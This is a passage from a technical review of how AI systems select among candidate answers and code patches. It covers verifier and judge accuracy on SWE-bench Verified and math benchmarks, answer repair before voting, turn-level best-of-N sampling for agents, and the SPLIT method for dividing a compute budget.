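where the sum runs over the K runs j, B_ij is the share of run j's bug tests that patch i passes, and R_ij is the share of its guard tests. The guard tests get more weight because the generated bug tests are sparser and noisier. Seven nearby pairs of weights changed the result on at most five of the 500 issues.

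| Choice among the eight patches | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Average single run, no selection | 339 |
| Best score on the run's own tests | 346 |
| First patch in order of size | 362 |
| Best score on all runs' tests | 376 |
| Perfect selector (coverage) | 408 |

A run's own tests hardly helped, probably because the agent had already revised its patch until those tests passed. Tests from other runs were more informative, but two or more patches still tied for best on 304 issues, and the system then submitted the shortest of them. Many of these ties were harmless, since all eight patches were correct on 234 issues. Bahrami and colleagues calculate that eight runs with this selector did about as well as 2.2 runs would have with a perfect one.

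The table below divides these systems' failures into the two kinds. The last row covers a second experiment by Ehrlich and colleagues, in which their selector chose among the final patches of five different systems.

| Generator | No correct patch | Correct patch missed | Missed patches as a share of failures | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 21.0% | 2.6% | 11% | 75% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 20.8% | 6.9% | 25% | 46% |
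| Qwen3.5-27B (Kozuchi) | 18.4% | 6.4% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 23.4% | 9.5% | 29% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CodeMonkeys) | 30.2% | 12.4% | 29% | 48% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 25.2% | 13.8% | 35% | 27% |
| Five different systems | 19.2% | 14.6% | 43% | 27% |

In every row, most failures had no correct patch in the pool, but a selector that recovers only half the available gain also loses a lot of accuracy. The CodeMonkeys selector missed correct patches on 12.4% of the issues. A perfect selector would have added 12.4 points without generating any more patches, although the other 71% of failures had no correct patch to select.

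The split between failures of generating and failures of choosing also depends on the size and variety of the pool. Pooling five systems raised coverage from 69.8% to 80.8%, and some generating failures became choosing failures. Accuracy rose from 57.4% to 66.2%, but a random choice among the five patches scored 60.9%, and the best single system scored 62.8%.

### What the judge has to go on

Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested whether missing information limited the judge by keeping the same pool of Qwen3.6-27B patches and changing only what the judge could see. Qwen3.6-27B was useless as a judge of single patches, accepting 94% of the correct ones and 96% of the wrong ones. When it compared pairs of patches and saw only the issue and the patches, it called 32% of the pairs ties and was right on 56% of the rest. With access to the whole code repository, it was right on 63%.

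Giving the judge access to the repository raised the share of issues resolved from 67.0% to 69.6% and recovery from 24% to 40%, while coverage stayed at 79.2%. These recovery figures imply that a single attempt solved about 63% of the issues. Elsewhere, the paper reports a single-attempt rate of 66.4% for a Qwen3.6-27B pool with the same coverage. With that baseline, recovery would rise from 5% to 25%, but the gain in issues resolved would still be 2.6 points. Each judgement took much longer with repository access because the judge had more to read.

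The paper's theory offers another remedy, which is to repeat a weak comparison many times. If the judge prefers the correct patch with probability ½ + σ and the comparisons are independent, then a majority of r comparisons prefers the wrong one with probability at most

e^(−2rσ²).

Here σ is the judge's edge over a coin toss. The bound guarantees an error rate below 5% with about ten comparisons when σ is 0.40, the value Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured on MATH. It requires about 185 comparisons for the judge with repository access (σ = 0.09) and about 940 for the judge without it (σ = 0.04). Repeated comparisons are not fully independent, though, and on the GPT-5.4 nano patches, increasing them from three to 15 per pair changed accuracy from 76.2% to 75.9%.

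The format of the judgement also matters, and it matters more when there are more answers to choose from. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote the answers and Qwen3-1.7B judged them.

| Answers per problem | Coverage | Majority voting | Scored one at a time | Compared in pairs | Problems with a tie for top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.6% | 49.6% | 57.0% | 60.2% | 56% |
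| 4 | 75.0% | 59.7% | 61.2% | 69.7% | 80% |
| 8 | 83.6% | 66.9% | 62.8% | 75.5% | 93% |

Going from four answers to eight raised coverage by 8.6 points, but one-at-a-time scoring gained only 1.6 points because ties became more common as the pool grew. Pairwise comparison recovered between 77% and 80% of the gap at every size. The extra samples would therefore look nearly useless to a developer scoring answers one at a time, but very useful to one comparing them in pairs.

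A judge can also select for the wrong thing. CommonGen asks for a sentence that contains a given set of words, which a program can check. Pairwise judging lowered the success rate on this task from 80.5% to 73.0%. In Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, a public program can check whether a plan works. The judges and the program both reached 99.0% on the completed tasks, but the full system with judges used 113.7 million tokens, while generating the plans and checking them with the program used 18.1 million.

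### A test that isolates choosing

Most failures on SWE-bench Verified come from generating, so its scores are a poor measure of how good a selector is. *FunDM* (Panchal, 2026) removed generation failures by using only tasks with both passing and failing runs, 100 in all. Nearly all the tasks had eight runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B. Choosing a run at random solves 54.9 of the tasks on average, and a perfect selector solves all 100.

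The judge, Qwen3-8B, was much smaller than the generator. It read the task and the recent part of each run, then estimated the probability that the final changes would pass the hidden tests. Submitting the run with the highest probability solved 74 tasks, a recovery of 42%. In each of the remaining 26 tasks, at least one run was correct but the judge ranked a failing run highest.

Panchal then reduced the compute this judge needs by distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce a larger one's outputs. The distilled judge runs only the first 24 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers and ends in a small scoring module with about one million trainable parameters. Panchal trained it on the full judge's probabilities for 1,600 runs on other tasks, without information about which runs had passed. Its selections solved an average of 74.6 of 100 tasks over five training runs, essentially the same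 as the full judge. The margin of error is about eight tasks either way, so the two could differ noticeably.

The result fits the earlier evidence that a checker need not be the better solver. It also shows how much accuracy a selector can lose on tasks the generator can solve. But the 100 tasks exclude those where every run passes or every run fails, so the gain on an ordinary mix of tasks would be smaller than 19 points.

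### Correct answers that the selector cannot read

Some accuracy is lost between generating and choosing. A small model may work out the right answer but stop before stating it, or give a number when the question asks for the letter of an option. A person would count such an answer as correct, but a program that extracts the letter finds none, so the answer gets no vote.

Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct but Unselectable*, separate ordinary coverage from "selectable coverage". To count towards selectable coverage, a problem needs a candidate that is correct, that the program can read, that has the required form, and that contains no leftover text likely to mislead the selector. Their method repairs the candidates before selection and leaves the selector unchanged:

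1. Ask the generator to finish incomplete answers.
2. Rewrite each final answer in the required form, such as a single letter.
3. Remove leftover instructions and near-duplicates.

On one MMLU-Pro question where the correct option was J, the program could read only five of the eight repaired answers. Three were A, one was J and one was F, so the vote chose A. If the three unreadable answers had all been J, J would have won by four votes to three.

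On GPQA-Diamond, the repairs raised accuracy from 5.6% to 19.2%, and changes to the generation step raised it further to 25.8%, about the same as the 25% expected from guessing. The baseline was far below chance because so many answers were unusable. The experiment is good evidence that formatting can hide a model's answers, but it doesn't show that the model could solve the problems. On MMLU-Pro, the repairs raised coverage but lowered accuracy by 0.85 points.

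Finishing an incomplete answer also generates new text, so part of the gain comes from generation, and Ma and colleagues did not equalise total compute. A developer can check for the basic problem by counting how many candidates the answer parser fails to read. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's empty responses on HLE were an extreme case of the same loss in a much stronger model.

### Choosing at every turn

Selecting among finished runs cannot raise coverage. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) instead select during the run. An agent works in turns, each consisting of an action, such as running a command, and its result. Here, the generator proposes N actions at every turn, a second model picks one, and the system executes only that action. The result goes into the record that both models read at the next turn.

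This changes which patches and programs the agent produces, so selection becomes part of generation. It also needs only one working environment, whereas eight complete attempts need eight copies. That is awkward if the agent is working on a user's own computer.

Bhandari and colleagues show that the agent does at least as well with the method as without it if the chosen actions have an average advantage of zero or more over the situations the agent actually reaches. An action's advantage is the chance of success after taking it, minus the chance of success if the agent had chosen in its usual way. The selector can therefore make some bad choices as long as the good ones outweigh them.

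Turn-level selection improved accuracy by 5–10% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of long command-line tasks. The agents also took fewer turns and repeated failed commands less often. These gains came with four or eight candidates per turn, while two gave nearly the same results as one. The generators were Qwen3.6-35B, which solves about 47% of the tasks alone, and K2-Horizon-375B, which solves about 73%. The selectors, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3, solve about 82% and 88%.

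The selectors were stronger than the generators, so the experiment has the same ambiguity as other tests with a strong checker. Even a gain of ten points would leave Qwen3.6-35B at 57%, far below what either selector achieves by doing the task itself. The method also takes a lot of compute. With eight candidates, a 100-turn task needs 800 proposed actions and 100 selector calls, each of which reads the history so far. Bhandari and colleagues call the method more of a thought experiment than a practical approach, and they leave versions that need less compute to later work.

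### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer who knows where accuracy is being lost still has to decide how to use the next unit of compute. It could pay for more samples, a larger model, a second model or more checking. Iyengar proposes a planning method called SPLIT, which makes the decision from a small set of problems with known answers:

1. Draw a pilot set of samples, typically 32 per problem, and record which are correct and which the verifier accepts.
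2. Estimate how the generators' success rates vary across problems, how often the generators fail on the same problems, and how often the verifier is wrong.
3. List the affordable plans. A plan specifies a model or a mix of two, the number of samples, and either the number of judge verdicts per sample or the strictness of the verifier's threshold.
4. Predict the accuracy of each plan with the success formula for imperfect verifiers, and use the plan with the highest prediction.

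Iyengar ran the planner on half of the problems in each benchmark and applied its plan to the other half. In each setting, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

| Fixed rule | Smallest average loss | Largest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the strongest model | 0.9 points (CodeContests) | 12.7 points (MATH) |
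| Solve-versus-verify rule | 0.05 points (MATH) | 11.9 points (MATH, other setting) |
| One judge verdict per sample | 0.1 points (MATH) | 2.6 points (GPQA) |
| Nine judge verdicts per sample | 1.7 points (MATH) | 3.8 points (GPQA) |
| Accept patches above a score of 0.5 | – | 2.6 points (SWE-bench Verified) |
| Random patch, no verifier | – | 3.6 points (SWE-bench Verified) |

*When to Solve, When to Verify* (Singhi et al., 2025) proposes the solve-versus-verify rule, in which the number of solutions grows as C^0.57 and the number of verifications per solution as C^0.39, where C is the budget. Ten times the budget then allows about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verifications of each.

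The rule's 11.9-point loss has little to do with the division between solving and verifying. Iyengar's adaptation also used the most accurate model from the pilot, Llama-3-70B, and a small budget did not cover even one sample from that model, so the system submitted nothing. SPLIT drew three samples from the 8B model instead and solved 36% of the problems. In the experiments with real judges, which test the division more directly, the rule lost 0.05 points on MATH and 1.2 on GPQA. Singhi and colleagues studied a single generator with a verifier that writes out its reasoning, so the comparison shows how well their rule transfers to other settings, not whether it holds in its original one.

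How strict a verifier should be depends on the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, filtering lowered accuracy for a single attempt (from 32.5% to 25.1%) but helped with more attempts. With two or more attempts, submitting the patch with the highest verifier score beat filtering at every threshold, and at 16 attempts it was 4.4 points ahead of the best threshold.

SPLIT can choose well even when its forecasts are poor, because it only has to rank the plans. If it overestimates every plan by ten points, the best plan still ranks first. On MATH, the forecast for the worst-predicted plan was off by 11.1 points on average, but the chosen plan was only 0.5 points below the best.

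SPLIT still depends on a suitable model of the verifier. On SWE-bench Verified, one version assumed the verifier was equally accurate on every kind of issue and lost 2.4 points, almost as many as the fixed threshold. The version that let accuracy vary by issue lost 0.3 points. Using the pilot data to choose between them automatically lost 0.6.

The system can also move some of the budget between problems while it runs. In simulations on CodeContests, stopping at the first accepted candidate saved 5–25% of the budget with almost no loss of accuracy. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems, and choosing the next model and problem as results came in, added 0.56 points on average.

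The pilot needs known correct answers, which are scarce in the settings where selection is hardest. For open-ended work, people would have to grade the pilot samples by hand. The pilot also has to use the models the system will run. When Iyengar forecast the coverage of 175 software agents from the 16 oldest ones, every method's forecast was far too low because the later agents were much stronger.
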